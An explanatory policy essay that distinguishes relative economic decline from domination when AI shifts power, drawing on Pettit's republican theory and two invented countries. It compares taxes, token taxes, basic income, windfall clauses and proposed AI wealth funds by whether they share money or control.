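# Remedies for inequality and remedies for domination when AI shifts power

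## What is the difference between falling behind and being dominated?

If advanced AI does most of the work, income may shift from workers to the owners of the AI, leaving most people with a smaller share of what the economy produces. A few companies or officials may also come to run systems that everyone else depends on, with nobody able to check how they use them. Proposals about AI often treat these two problems as one, but the usual remedies differ. They are taxes, cash payments and subsidies for a shrinking share, and breakups, vetoes and constitutional limits for unchecked power.

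Risk researchers already list the two problems separately. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks, including "power centralization" and "inequality & unemployment". The experts gave each of these two risks a more than 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, even if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions. But the experts were rating categories the researchers had given them, so the survey doesn't show whether one of these problems causes the other.

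### Relative decline, domination and concentration

Relative decline means that a group's share of income, wealth or influence falls, whether its absolute position worsens, holds steady or improves. Suppose nine-tenths of a population earn 60 of the 100 units of national income. AI then triples national income to 300 units, of which they earn 90. Their income has risen by half, but their share has fallen from 60 percent to 30 percent.

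Domination is a relation between an agent who holds power and a person exposed to it. The philosopher Philip Pettit, who did much to develop the modern version of the idea, takes it from ancient Rome, where the master of a slave was a *dominus*. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that someone interferes with your choice by removing an option, penalizing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. A person, company or state dominates you when it has the power to interfere at will, or more or less at will, even if it never uses that power.

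The standard example of domination is a slave with a kindly master. The slave does as he likes, perhaps for life, but only because the master lets him. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit 2024) gives two modern parallels: a husband with legal or cultural powers that his wife lacks, and an employer who may fire staff at will. The husband and the employer may be entirely benevolent, and may even wish they did not have this power, but the wife and the staff still depend on that goodwill lasting.

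A rival view, which Pettit associates with Isaiah Berlin, counts people as free so long as nobody interferes with them. Oddly, this implies that a slave who learns to read his master's moods, and so escapes more whippings, grows freer year by year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* entry concludes that the aim should be to make the master less of a master, rather than a better person. Pettit gave a political example in Persuasion, an online magazine. In the 1760s the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax on its American colonies, but at the same time declared its right to impose such taxes whenever it wished, so it kept the power to bring the tax back.

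Power over others is not domination when the people under it control it. In another of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice, however much she begs. Bob can now block her choices, but he does so on her instructions. Philosophers disagree about what keeps power from being dominating. On a procedural reading, it is enough that effective, publicly known rules reliably constrain the power. On a democratic reading, the people subject to the power must themselves control it, directly or indirectly. The democratic reading is more useful for AI, because most of the worry about AI companies would remain if a company followed fixed, public rules about whom it serves but its users had no part in making or enforcing them.

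Pettit distinguishes being dominated by an agent who can interfere with you now from the possibility that some agent will one day gain that power. An AI company that might become indispensable in ten years poses a risk of domination, which is a reason for precaution, but it does not yet dominate its users.

Some writers think people are already dominated in some settings. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, applies Pettit's definition to advertising and social media algorithms, and argues that people adjust their behaviour to these systems even when nothing interferes with them. Hamilton gives the example of a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that targeted advertisements don't give away the surprise. This is a mild case of domination, since the private window works. Hamilton makes a stronger case with the broader point that users have few ways to hold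 the companies behind the algorithms to account.

Finally, concentration means that a few people hold decisive power over many, through a company, a state or both. *Extreme power concentration*, a briefing from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, warns of an extreme case in which a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. Domination depends on whether people can check the power held over them, not on how many people hold it. A café owner who can sack her only waiter on a whim dominates him without any significant concentration of power. The US Federal Reserve holds a great deal of discretionary power in one institution, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as no loss of freedom as long as the institution answers to publicly understood goals and limits.

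### Two invented countries

In the first hypothetical country, Ebbland, AI has tripled output, and the share going to nine-tenths of the people has halved, as in the arithmetic above. Five companies sell AI services of similar quality, and the law requires them to let customers move their files and settings to a rival, which takes an afternoon. Strict limits on donations keep rich people from financing parties. Voters voted out the last government and could do the same to this one.

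In Keyland everyone has the same income, including the directors of the one company that supplies AI. Residents use its system to work, bank, see a doctor and deal with public offices. The company may close any account without giving a reason, and no court or ministry can overrule it. It has never closed one, but residents are still careful when they write about the company.

Most people in Ebbland have fallen behind, but nobody dominates them. In Keyland everyone depends on the company's permission, even though nobody has fallen behind. A tax that moved 90 of Ebbland's 300 units of income from the top tenth to everyone else would restore the old 60 percent share. Keyland has no such gap for the tax to close, and any extra payment would go into an account that the company can shut. Keyland needs a second supplier, a court that can reopen accounts, or some other check that residents take part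 in, none of which would change anyone's income.

Falling behind and being dominated are easy to tell apart in Ebbland because its people became richer in absolute terms. If the change had left them destitute, the two problems would have begun to overlap. Pettit argues for welfare laws partly on this ground. When a new technology makes workers' hard-earned skills worthless, other people can exploit their need to extract contracts under which those people will dominate them. So the level to which people fall matters for domination in a way that their share of the total may not.

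Ebbland's inequality can be harmful even though it falls short of domination. The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whom Pettit is answering, holds that people can have a complaint about ranking below others in power or status even when nobody could interfere with them. An Ebblander who has half the influence on national life that her parents had may reasonably resent it. Because her complaint is about rank, the remedy has to change the ranking.

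### Cash-flow rights and control rights

An ordinary company share combines two kinds of rights that lawyers can separate. Cash-flow rights are rights to receive money from an asset, such as dividends or the proceeds of a sale. Control rights are rights to decide how the asset is used, such as votes, vetoes and seats on a board. Suppose a company's founders hold 10 million shares with ten votes each, and the public holds 90 million shares with one vote each. The founders are entitled to 10 percent of the money and cast about 53 percent of the votes.

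Keyland could have reached its strange condition by giving every resident an equal, non-voting share in the AI company and paying out all the profits. The residents would then hold all the cash-flow rights and none of the control rights. For an AI system, control rights include deciding who may use it, what it will refuse to do, whose instructions override whose, and when to switch it off. A regulator who can veto the release of a new model holds a control right but collects no money from it.

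Redistribution and deconcentration remedies mainly move different kinds of rights. Redistribution moves income, wealth or services to people who have less, while deconcentration divides, limits or shares the power to decide.

| Family | Examples | What it mainly moves | Problem it addresses | Fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redistribution | Taxes, cash payments, subsidies, free access to AI | Money and services | Relative decline | Ebbland |
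| Deconcentration | Breakups, separation of functions, vetoes, independent oversight | Control | Concentration and domination | Keyland |

It is hard to tell from some proposals' names whether they address inequality or domination. A windfall clause is a firm's advance commitment to give away a set share of its profits if they become extremely large. An AI wealth fund is a publicly held fund that owns shares in AI companies, or in the wider economy, for citizens' benefit. Both are mainly ways to share money, and their terms determine whether they also share control. Structural separation, which bars a firm from owning businesses at two given stages of a supply chain, mainly limits control but can also shift profits.

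Taking control away from its present holder does not by itself end domination. If Keyland's government took over the power to close accounts, and neither voters nor courts could restrain it, the government would dominate the residents instead. The Romans called domination by private parties *dominium* and domination by the state *imperium*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Domination* (2018).

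### Can one remedy serve for both?

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, draws much the same distinction between two economic dangers of AI and proposes the same remedy for both. He first discusses job loss, for which he proposes progressive taxation, possibly aimed at AI companies in particular, along with philanthropy and other measures. He then turns to the economic concentration of power, which he describes as a problem separate from "economic inequality per se".

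Amodei worries that a small group may become so rich that it effectively controls government policy. He also worries that ordinary citizens may lose the influence they get from being needed to run the economy, which he regards as democracy's last safeguard. AI researchers call a broader version of this second worry gradual disempowerment. Amodei noted that John D. Rockefeller's fortune, the largest of the Gilded Age, came to about 2 percent of US output. The same fraction today would be around $600 billion, and Elon Musk already had roughly $700 billion. Amodei thought AI could push personal fortunes well into the trillions.

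Amodei wrote that the economic measures he had already described, together with a revival of philanthropy, could address job displacement and concentrated economic power "at once". He also wanted AI companies to stay out of political alliances and AI development to remain accountable to the public, and he ended the discussion by urging the leaders of the boom to give away "both their wealth and their power". The claim that taxes and gifts can address both problems needs testing.

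His own account of the danger suggests it might hold where the rich gain control of policy by spending money, since a tax that shrinks their fortunes leaves them less to spend. But a donor who gives away billions in dividends may still keep every vote on the board. It looks harder to defend for citizens whose labour nobody needs, because a cheque does not make them necessary again and leaves them dependent on whoever decides whether the cheques continue.

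People can mistake domination for mere inequality, or a harmless inequality for domination. The worst result would be a remedy that makes the problem it leaves untreated harder to reverse.

Many people would reject the distinction because money buys power. They have a good case, and AI may improve it. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the research group Forethought, told 80,000 Hours that AI could greatly strengthen the loop between wealth and power. Today, a billionaire who wants a large project done must find skilled people willing to do it, and organisations become unwieldy past a certain size. With AI workers, the billionaire could pay for more computing power and make more copies. Power also brings wealth, since people who seize a government or a leading company are well placed to enrich themselves. Poverty exposes people to domination too, and Pettit expects that citizens will probably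 need a high level of redistribution to look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference.

Some socialists go further and see domination in the distribution of property itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tradition of labour republicans who argued that when a few people own all the land and tools, a worker has to take some master, even if no particular employer has power over her yet. On this view, Ebbland's division of income could not be free of domination if a few families owned everything people there need to earn a living.

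These arguments show that wealth often leads to power and poverty often leads to dependence, but the strength of these effects varies. Rich people can buy more influence over policy where donations are unlimited than where the law caps them tightly. Someone who owns all the tools has less power over people who can live decently without working for him. Pettit himself accepts that some people may be much richer or more influential than others in a society of equally free citizens. He calls equality of standing and equality of resources "distinct" ideals, though the first requires some degree of the second.

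Hadshar's scenarios show that economic inequality and domination do not always go together. In one, American voters choose whichever candidate offers the best handouts and grow richer, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment behind the scenes. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that existing laws and institutions might keep political influence spread out even if a few people held most of the power to earn money. In another scenario, which Hadshar described to 80,000 Hours, a head of state has the government's AI systems trained to obey him personally and later uses them to cancel an election. He needs no private fortune to do this, so a wealth tax would not stop him.

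## What do taxes and cash payments change?

In theory, a single tax restores Ebbland's old division of income. A real government would first have to raise the money, and many governments raise most of their revenue by taxing wages, which AI may shrink.

### Why tax revenue could fall behind

Taxes on labour bring in about three-quarters of US federal revenue, according to Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*. When a company replaces an employee with an AI service, the government loses the income tax she paid and the payroll tax she and the company paid. Her wages turn into profit for the company or its AI supplier, or into lower prices. The government taxes profit too, but more lightly and often later. Shareholders owe capital gains tax only when they sell, and their heirs can escape tax on gains made before the shareholder's death. Ramzanali adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no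 federal corporate income tax because they are not yet profitable.

In the most extreme scenario in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026), AI adds a percentage point a year to productivity growth, pushes many people out of work permanently, and sends all the extra income to owners of capital in the richest fifth of households. The paper assumes that the government would collect about 15 cents of each extra dollar in tax, compared with about 26 cents if the same households earned it in the usual mix of wages and profits.

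So revenue may well shrink as a share of the economy while it grows in dollars. In all four of their scenarios, federal debt after thirty years is 39 to 49 percentage points lower relative to output than it would be without the extra growth. In the mildest scenario, 30 of the 39 points come from federal spending that grows more slowly than the economy. Pensions for people who have already retired, for example, rise with prices but not with wages, so retirees fall behind as the economy grows. A government that wanted to protect their share of income would have to spend some of the improvement on them.

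If labour's share kept falling, higher taxes on wages could not make up the difference. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, give a formula for the most that a government can raise from labour, as a share of output:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how much people cut back on work when taxes on their pay rise. If ε is 0.5, the ceiling is about 46 percent of output when workers earn 60 percent of income, and under 10 percent when they earn 10 percent.

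*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) proposes starting with taxes on consumption. People who live on dividends pay such a tax whenever they spend, and it doesn't discourage companies from investing. A flat consumption tax charges rich and poor the same rate, so in their model the government returns the money in equal payments to everyone. Suppose a 20 percent tax raises enough to pay each person $10,000. Someone who spends $20,000 a year pays $4,000 in tax and comes out $6,000 ahead, while someone who spends $1 million pays $200,000 and ends up $190,000 behind.

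Korinek and Lockwood also favour heavy taxes on rents, which are returns above what an investor needed to invest at all, such as a monopoly's excess profit. In theory these taxes don't discourage investment, though a tax office will struggle to tell a rent from the reward for a risky bet that paid off. They rank taxes on robots or computing hardware lower because these make productive equipment more expensive. They would rely on taxing AI capital only if AI systems came to use up a large share of resources for their own purposes, in which case their simplest model gives a rate of about 4 percent a year.

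In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel are sceptical of any tax that singles out AI. A tax high enough to slow the spread of AI would shrink its own base, so one that raises a lot of money probably isn't slowing AI much. They would rather strengthen taxes on all capital income, for instance by raising corporate and capital gains rates or ending the tax break for heirs. But capital can move abroad, and Dynan and colleagues warn that a country acting alone would collect less and lose more growth.

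### A tax on tokens

AI companies often bill by the token, a small piece of text or other data that a model reads or produces. Irwin and colleagues propose a surcharge on that bill. At a 10 percent rate, an AI company would owe the government 10 cents for every $1 of tokens it sold. The tax would apply only to final use, such as a household's use of a chatbot, and not to a chatbot that one business sells to another. AI companies with revenue below a set threshold would be exempt. The customer's country would receive the money, so Greece or Argentina could collect it without having an AI company of its own.

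The cloud company whose computers run the model would work out the tax and report it to the government. Since AI companies would gain by under-reporting, the cloud company would first compare the token counts they report with its own usage records, without looking inside the model. If that failed, it would apply a standard charge based on average use for that type of model and language, much as Norway uses standard prices to tax oil. As a last resort, outside auditors would examine how the model generated its output.

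Irwin and colleagues concede that nobody has solved the technical problems of the first two steps, so for now the tax would depend on the intrusive third one. An AI company could split the same text into fewer tokens for the tax office, secretly substitute a cheaper model, or leave out reasoning that the auditor never sees. A firm could also avoid the tax by running a freely downloadable model on its own machines. Irwin and colleagues suggest finding such firms through an international register of advanced chips, which would be a large undertaking for a sales tax. A company that owns both the model and the cloud, as Google does, would be checking itself.

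The exemption for business use leaves another gap. A call centre that replaced its staff with AI would pay no token tax, even though the government would lose the taxes on their wages. Korinek and Lockwood defend the exemption because taxing what firms use in production makes the economy less efficient, and the government can tax the finished product when somebody buys it.

A bill introduced in the House of Representatives in August 2026 targets automation more directly. According to Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), large AI companies would pay tax on their tokens or their AI revenue, and a firm that used a freely available model to cut workforce costs would pay the tax itself. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, puts the starting rates at 2 percent of token value or 3 percent of revenue, whichever raises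 more, while unemployment is 5 percent or less. The rates would rise with unemployment. The government would spend the money on public jobs in fields such as housing and child care, so it would offer people who lost work to AI jobs instead of cheques.

### What Amodei and Anthropic would pay for

Amodei's January essay discussed progressive taxation in fairly general terms. By June 2026 he had published a longer list of proposals in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, along with a policy framework from his company. The framework (Anthropic, 2026) ties its proposals to the unemployment rate. At around 5 percent unemployment, it would create investment accounts for all working-age adults, insure workers against a drop in wages, and give tax credits to firms that retain staff and move them into new roles. At around 10 percent, it would expand unemployment insurance and add payments for basic needs.

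Anthropic considers universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions, only for unemployment beyond any historical peak. Even then, it is one of several candidates that the company is "not yet ready to advocate". Amodei goes a little further. He thinks long-term income support will probably be necessary if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, and he suggests funding a basic income through taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. Dynan and colleagues calculate that paying each person $15,000 a year would cost the United States more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest.

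Several of these measures reward people for working or firms for employing them. They may keep incomes up, but they don't all help someone who wants to turn down a job.

| Measure | Who gets the money | Can a person refuse a job and still benefit? |
|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance | Displaced workers who take a lower-paid job | No |
| Retention tax credit | Firms that keep and redeploy staff | No |
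| Unemployment insurance | People who have lost a job | Usually only for a time, while looking for suitable work |
| Basic needs payments | People whose insurance has run out, and new workers who can't find a job | Depends on the rules; new workers must document their search |
| Investment account | Account holders | Yes, but savings build slowly and withdrawals may have conditions |
| Universal basic income | Everyone | Yes |

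The evidence for the early measures is mixed, as Anthropic acknowledges. In US research, wage insurance got more people back into work and roughly paid for itself, but studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Retention credits can preserve jobs in a downturn but can also keep unproductive firms in business.

### What $1,000 a month did

Two non-profit organisations in Texas and Illinois gave 1,000 randomly chosen people an unconditional $1,000 a month for three years, and gave a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) followed both groups through surveys, government records and a phone app. The participants were aged 21 to 40, and their household income averaged about $29,900, so the larger payment raised it by some 40 percent.

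Recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group, and their labour market participation was 4.1 percentage points lower. Excluding the payments, they earned about $1,800 a year less. They spent most of the freed time on leisure. They reported greater well-being in the first year, but the difference had disappeared by the second.

Some of the results bear on whether money helps people refuse a bad job or leave a bad partner. The average spell out of work lasted 7.8 months in the comparison group and 0.8 months longer among recipients, so the payments may have let some people hold out for a better job. But the researchers asked in detail about working conditions and could rule out even small improvements in job quality. They also found no significant net change in marriage or divorce, though this could hide some people leaving partners and others staying.

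A secure income might still give people the power to refuse. The payments stopped after three years, and $12,000 a year is hard to live on without other income, so few recipients could safely have quit for good. Employers presumably didn't know which workers were getting the money, so they had no reason to treat them better for fear of losing them.

A thousand recipients spread across the Dallas and Chicago regions were also too few to change local wages or rents, as payments to everyone might. Non-profits ran the programme, so the trial did not test the effects of the taxes that a national scheme would need. Wages for low-paid workers were rising fast at the time, whereas advocates of basic income in an AI economy assume that jobs will be scarce. Economists have tried to estimate what the trial could not show by modelling whole economies, but Dynan and colleagues report that the results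 vary. They add that if there were permanently too few jobs, policymakers might not mind people working less.

### The power to say no

Pettit made the republican case for such payments in *A Republican Right to Basic Income?* (2007). He argued that when jobs are scarce, a worker with nothing to fall back on has to put up with an employer's petty abuse. A basic income lets her leave, and it can do the same for a wife who depends on her husband's earnings. The income must be a right, because if officials could refuse it at their discretion, recipients would be at their mercy.

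In *Independence, Propertylessness, and Basic Income* (2013), the philosopher Karl Widerquist goes further and treats freedom as the effective power to refuse to work for or with other people. People without property lack this power because others control everything they would need to live on their own. Widerquist therefore wants an unconditional income large enough to cover basic needs, which the US trial did not provide.

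The argument works well for the waiter whose boss can sack him on a whim. With a basic income he can quit, and if the town has twenty cafés he can take his time choosing another. His boss knows this, so she has a reason to treat him decently. If she could replace him with a machine, he could still quit to escape her power, but the threat of quitting would give him no influence over her.

Being able to leave protects people much less when there is only one provider. A resident of Keyland with twice the income would still have no rival company to switch to. Most people also can't easily leave their state, which would usually be the one paying them. Irwin and colleagues fear that governments that depend on taxes on AI would become like those that depend on oil, with little reason to look after their citizens. A basic income paid from those taxes would still protect people from bad employers,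 as long as the government chose to pay it.

Taxes can also reduce the power of the people who pay them, whatever the government does with the money. Dynan and colleagues expect higher taxes on capital to raise the relative political power of everyone below the top. The rate would have to be high to make much difference to the largest fortunes. Dynan and colleagues discuss a California proposal to tax billionaires a total of 5 percent of their wealth over five years. A tax of that size would reduce a $1 trillion fortune to $950 billion, still far above the roughly $600 billion that would match Rockefeller's fortune as a share of the economy.

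Founders can even lose control of their company if they have to sell shares to pay a tax. If the founders in the earlier example sold 2 million of their 10 million ten-vote shares, and each share sold then carried only one vote, as is common, their share of the votes would drop from about 53 percent to about 47 percent. If they paid the tax out of dividends or other savings, they would keep their majority.

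Taxes and payments can therefore replace most of Ebbland's lost income and free many people from dependence on a particular boss or partner. High enough taxes can also limit what the rich spend on politics. But taxes and payments would not give Keyland's residents a way to challenge a closed account, or stop a head of state whose AI systems obey only him. In his June essay, Amodei discusses state power separately from taxes and income support, and proposes that fully autonomous weapons be answerable to courts, legislation and senior human commanders.

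## Do windfall clauses and AI wealth funds share money, control or both?

A tax takes part of a company's profit but doesn't change who owns it. Windfall clauses and AI wealth funds would give the public something closer to ownership, a lasting claim on what AI companies earn or are worth. Owners can often vote as well as collect income, so these schemes might help Keyland in a way that taxes can't, but most of them share only money. Of the main proposals so far, only a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would clearly share control too, because its shares would come with votes.

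### How a windfall clause works

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies promise, while enormous profits are still unlikely, to give away part of any they later make. It treats profits above 1 percent of gross world product, the output of the whole world economy, as a windfall. Its illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets, so each rate applies only to the profit within its band.

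| Annual profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in that band given away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 percent | 0 percent |
| 0.1 to 1 percent | 1 percent |
| 1 to 10 percent | 20 percent |
| Above 10 percent | 50 percent |

Suppose a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is forecast to be $268 trillion. It would owe nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 percent of the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20 percent of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, or just under 10 percent of the profit. A company that made $500 billion in profit that year would owe about $2.3 billion.

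Under the windfall clause, Apple would have owed nothing in 2018, when its profits were about 0.06 percent of world output. The clause would also do little about wealth spread over several large companies. If five companies each made profits equal to 0.9 percent of world output, together they would earn 4.5 percent of world output and give away 0.04 percent of it.

Company directors must act in the company's interest. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that they may still promise away hundreds of billions of dollars under the law of Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated. Delaware courts usually defer to directors' business judgment, though they expect donations to be reasonable in size. O'Keefe and colleagues think a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the company signs. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005,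 when the company was worth around $100 million. The more than $5 billion he later made from them doesn't make the original grant excessive.

The clause's proposers estimate that its expected cost is modest. If a company has a 1 percent chance of earning that $5 trillion every year from 2060 onwards, and discounts future costs by 10 percent a year, the promise costs it about $650 million today. For comparison, the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave about $414 million in the same 2010 dollars. In return, the company might recruit researchers more easily and face less risk that governments would tax or seize its profits.

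This argument weakens as a windfall becomes more likely, because the promise becomes more expensive and harder for directors to justify to shareholders. O'Keefe and colleagues warned in 2020 that time was running out. OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT, and by 2026 investors valued the company at $852 billion.

### Who would make the company pay?

Under a windfall clause, a company would sign a contract with a distributor, an organisation set up to receive and spend the money. The distributor could sue if the company refused to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues also try to prevent the obvious ways of avoiding payment. The clause would count the profits of the whole corporate group, in case a company booked its profits in a subsidiary. If the company sold its AI to a firm that hadn't signed, the sale price would count as profit.

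The harder problem is that a company with windfall profits would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world. It might bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers, or overwhelm the distributor in court. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest making the company pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor a stake in the company and access to any AI that would help the company win the case. The last suggestion shows how much a promise to share money can depend on a check on power. A company that could ignore the courts, as Keyland's can, could also ignore the clause.

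O'Keefe and colleagues accept that their windfall clause shares profits without sharing control of AI. A company could pay in shares instead of cash, but they recommend non-voting shares. They expect the payments to reduce a successful company's power only slightly. The body that distributes the money would also gain considerable power, since it would decide who got hundreds of billions of dollars a year. They suggest electing some of its decision-makers, or letting people challenge its management in court.

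### When would companies sign?

A company might fear that signing would help its rivals. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) address this with a clause that takes effect only if every competitor signs. They add it to an existing model of a race to build transformative AI, in which taking care slows a company down. The winner's safety, *s*, is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. When the companies know each other's capabilities,

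s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

Δ is the winner's lead in capability over the runner-up. The variable e measures how much a company hates losing, from 0, where a rival's victory is as good as its own, to 1, where a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. With a lead of 0.2 and an e of 0.5, the winner's safety is 0.4, which means a 60 percent chance of disaster.

A windfall clause makes losing less painful, because part of the prize goes to the same good causes whoever wins. If the winner gives away a share τ, and a company loses a fraction d of the value of each dollar when it goes to those causes instead of to itself, e shrinks to

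e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

Suppose the companies pledge two-thirds of the prize to causes that they value three-quarters as much as their own profits, so that d is one-quarter. Then e falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and the winner can be completely safe. Because disaster no longer threatens the prize, the winner's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.83 and the loser's from 0.2 to 0.67, on a scale where keeping the whole prize for certain is worth 1.

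Bova and colleagues find that companies gain more from signing a windfall clause when the race is more dangerous, such as when there are more competitors or their capabilities are closer. But a company with a lead of at least e would be fully safe anyway, so signing would only reduce its profit. The company furthest ahead, and so best placed to dominate everyone else, may therefore have the least reason to sign.

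The model also assumes that the winner keeps its promise and that the companies can share the prize. Bova and colleagues note that the prize could be economic power instead of profit. A clause that gives away only cash would leave that power with the winner, so a company racing for control would have less reason to slow down.

### What happened to real pledges

OpenAI adopted something like a windfall clause in 2019, when it set up a for-profit arm under its nonprofit parent. It announced that its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they invested, with any excess going to the nonprofit. The company negotiated later caps investor by investor, and chief executive Sam Altman said in 2021 that the cap was down to a single-digit multiple, according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*.

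*OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public* reports that OpenAI removed its limit on investors' returns when it restructured in 2025. It also reports that the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 percent of the company and continues to oversee it.

The Foundation may be better off than under the old caps in ordinary circumstances, but much worse off after a windfall. As an invented example, suppose the caps together let investors and employees receive up to $1 trillion. If the company paid out $500 billion over its lifetime, the Foundation might have received nothing under the caps, but its 26 percent stake would now bring it $130 billion. If the company paid out $5 trillion, the Foundation would have received $4 trillion under the caps but would now receive $1.3 trillion.

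The nonprofit could have insisted on the profit cap, but the company wanted money from investors who wanted the cap gone. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, could have gone to court, but they negotiated with OpenAI for 18 months and accepted a deal without the cap. Ordinary people, who were supposed to benefit from the excess profits, generally have no right to sue over a charity's decisions.

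All of Anthropic's co-founders have instead personally pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, according to Amodei's January essay. Nobody can force a founder to keep such a promise unless she also signs a binding contract with a charity. The best-known precedent is the Giving Pledge, in which billionaires promise to donate more than half their wealth, and it isn't binding either. O'Keefe and colleagues contrast it with Founders Pledge, whose members make a binding commitment to donate part of what they earn when they sell their shares.

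A wealth pledge can reduce a founder's control, but only if she gives away voting shares and lets someone else vote them. The founders in the earlier example held 10 million ten-vote shares, which gave them about 53 percent of the votes. If they gave 8 million of those shares to independent charities, and the shares dropped to one vote each when transferred, the founders would keep about 17 percent of the votes. If they gave the same shares to a foundation they ran, and the shares kept their extra votes, they would still control the company.

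### Three funds proposed in 2026

AI wealth funds would give the public a stake before any windfall arrives. OpenAI proposed one in April 2026, in a paper of policy ideas for a world with superintelligence. The Decoder reports that the proposed Public Wealth Fund would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay the returns directly to citizens. The paper left governments and AI companies to decide who would provide the initial money. Futurism objected that the fund would tie the public's welfare to the tech industry's booms and busts, and Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) described doubts about OpenAI's motives. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". By June the company had received more than 400 responses and was choosing whom to fund for further research.

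A more concrete version emerged in July. Altman had suggested that leading AI companies each give 5 percent of their equity to a US sovereign fund, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* puts OpenAI's own donation at 1 to 5 percent and reports that the company had discussed the plan with White House officials for over a year.

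The American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which Sanders introduced in June, would take ten times as much and be compulsory. Companies with more than $200 million in annual sales from AI, including data centres and advanced robotics, would pay a one-time tax of 50 percent in stock. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 more and give them to the government. If it issued more shares later, it would owe more tax, so existing investors couldn't dilute the public's half.

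The bill would also force companies such as Google, which sells both AI and advertising, to separate their AI businesses from everything else within 90 days. Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* that the AI company could not own shares in the other business, lend it money or share directors with it. The public would then have a stake only in the AI business.

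A seven-member commission would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. According to the bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the commission would include people representing labour, fund management, AI safety, privacy and public safety, with no more than four members from one party. The commission would also place representatives on company boards. American Action Forum reports that these representatives would have to pursue goals such as worker welfare and public safety even at the expense of profit, and that shareholders could not sue them for doing so.

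| Proposal | Where the shares come from | Votes | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Left open | Not settled | Policy idea; OpenAI was choosing research grants in June |
| 5 percent stake | Donations by AI companies | Not settled | Talks with the White House, reported in July |
| Sanders bill | 50 percent tax paid in new stock | Yes, cast by a commission | Still a proposal in late August |

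Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The bill might also fail in court. In August the Congressional Research Service, which advises US lawmakers, warned of constitutional challenges, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50% stake in AI companies* (2026). O'Keefe and colleagues had raised one such problem in 2020, noting that the US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes. Sanders calls his transfer a tax, and a court might have to decide whether it is one.

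### The same cheque with and without votes

Sen. Bernie Sanders' proposed fund would pay out 5 percent of its value each year, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. On $7 trillion, that is $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. A 5 percent stake in OpenAI, at its $852 billion valuation, would be worth $42.6 billion and would give each American about $6 a year at the same payout rate. If every company covered by the Sanders bill gave a 5 percent stake instead of 50 percent, the annual payment would be about $100 per person.

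Control depends on whether the shares carry votes, but none of these payments does. If the Sanders tax applied to the same founders' company, the company would issue the fund a matching set of ten-vote and one-vote shares. The fund would then have half the votes, and the founders' share of the votes would drop from about 53 percent to about 26 percent. If Congress changed the bill so that the fund received only non-voting shares, the fund would still own half the company and each American would still get about $1,000, but the founders would keep their 53 percent of the votes.

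With half the votes, the commission could block any proposal that needed a majority of shareholders, such as a merger or a new director. But shareholders rarely vote on which customers a company serves or what its AI refuses to do, so on those questions the commission would have to rely on its board representatives. Keyland residents would still have a real, if indirect, check on the company. If it closed a resident's account, that person could lobby the commission and vote for politicians who promised to appoint better commissioners.

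The commission could itself become too powerful. It would hold half the votes in every large AI company, whereas today different people run those companies. American Action Forum warns that representatives with identical instructions could lead rival companies to act alike, even though the bill forbids the commission from coordinating how they compete. A president whose party controlled Congress might also fill four of the commission's seven seats with allies.

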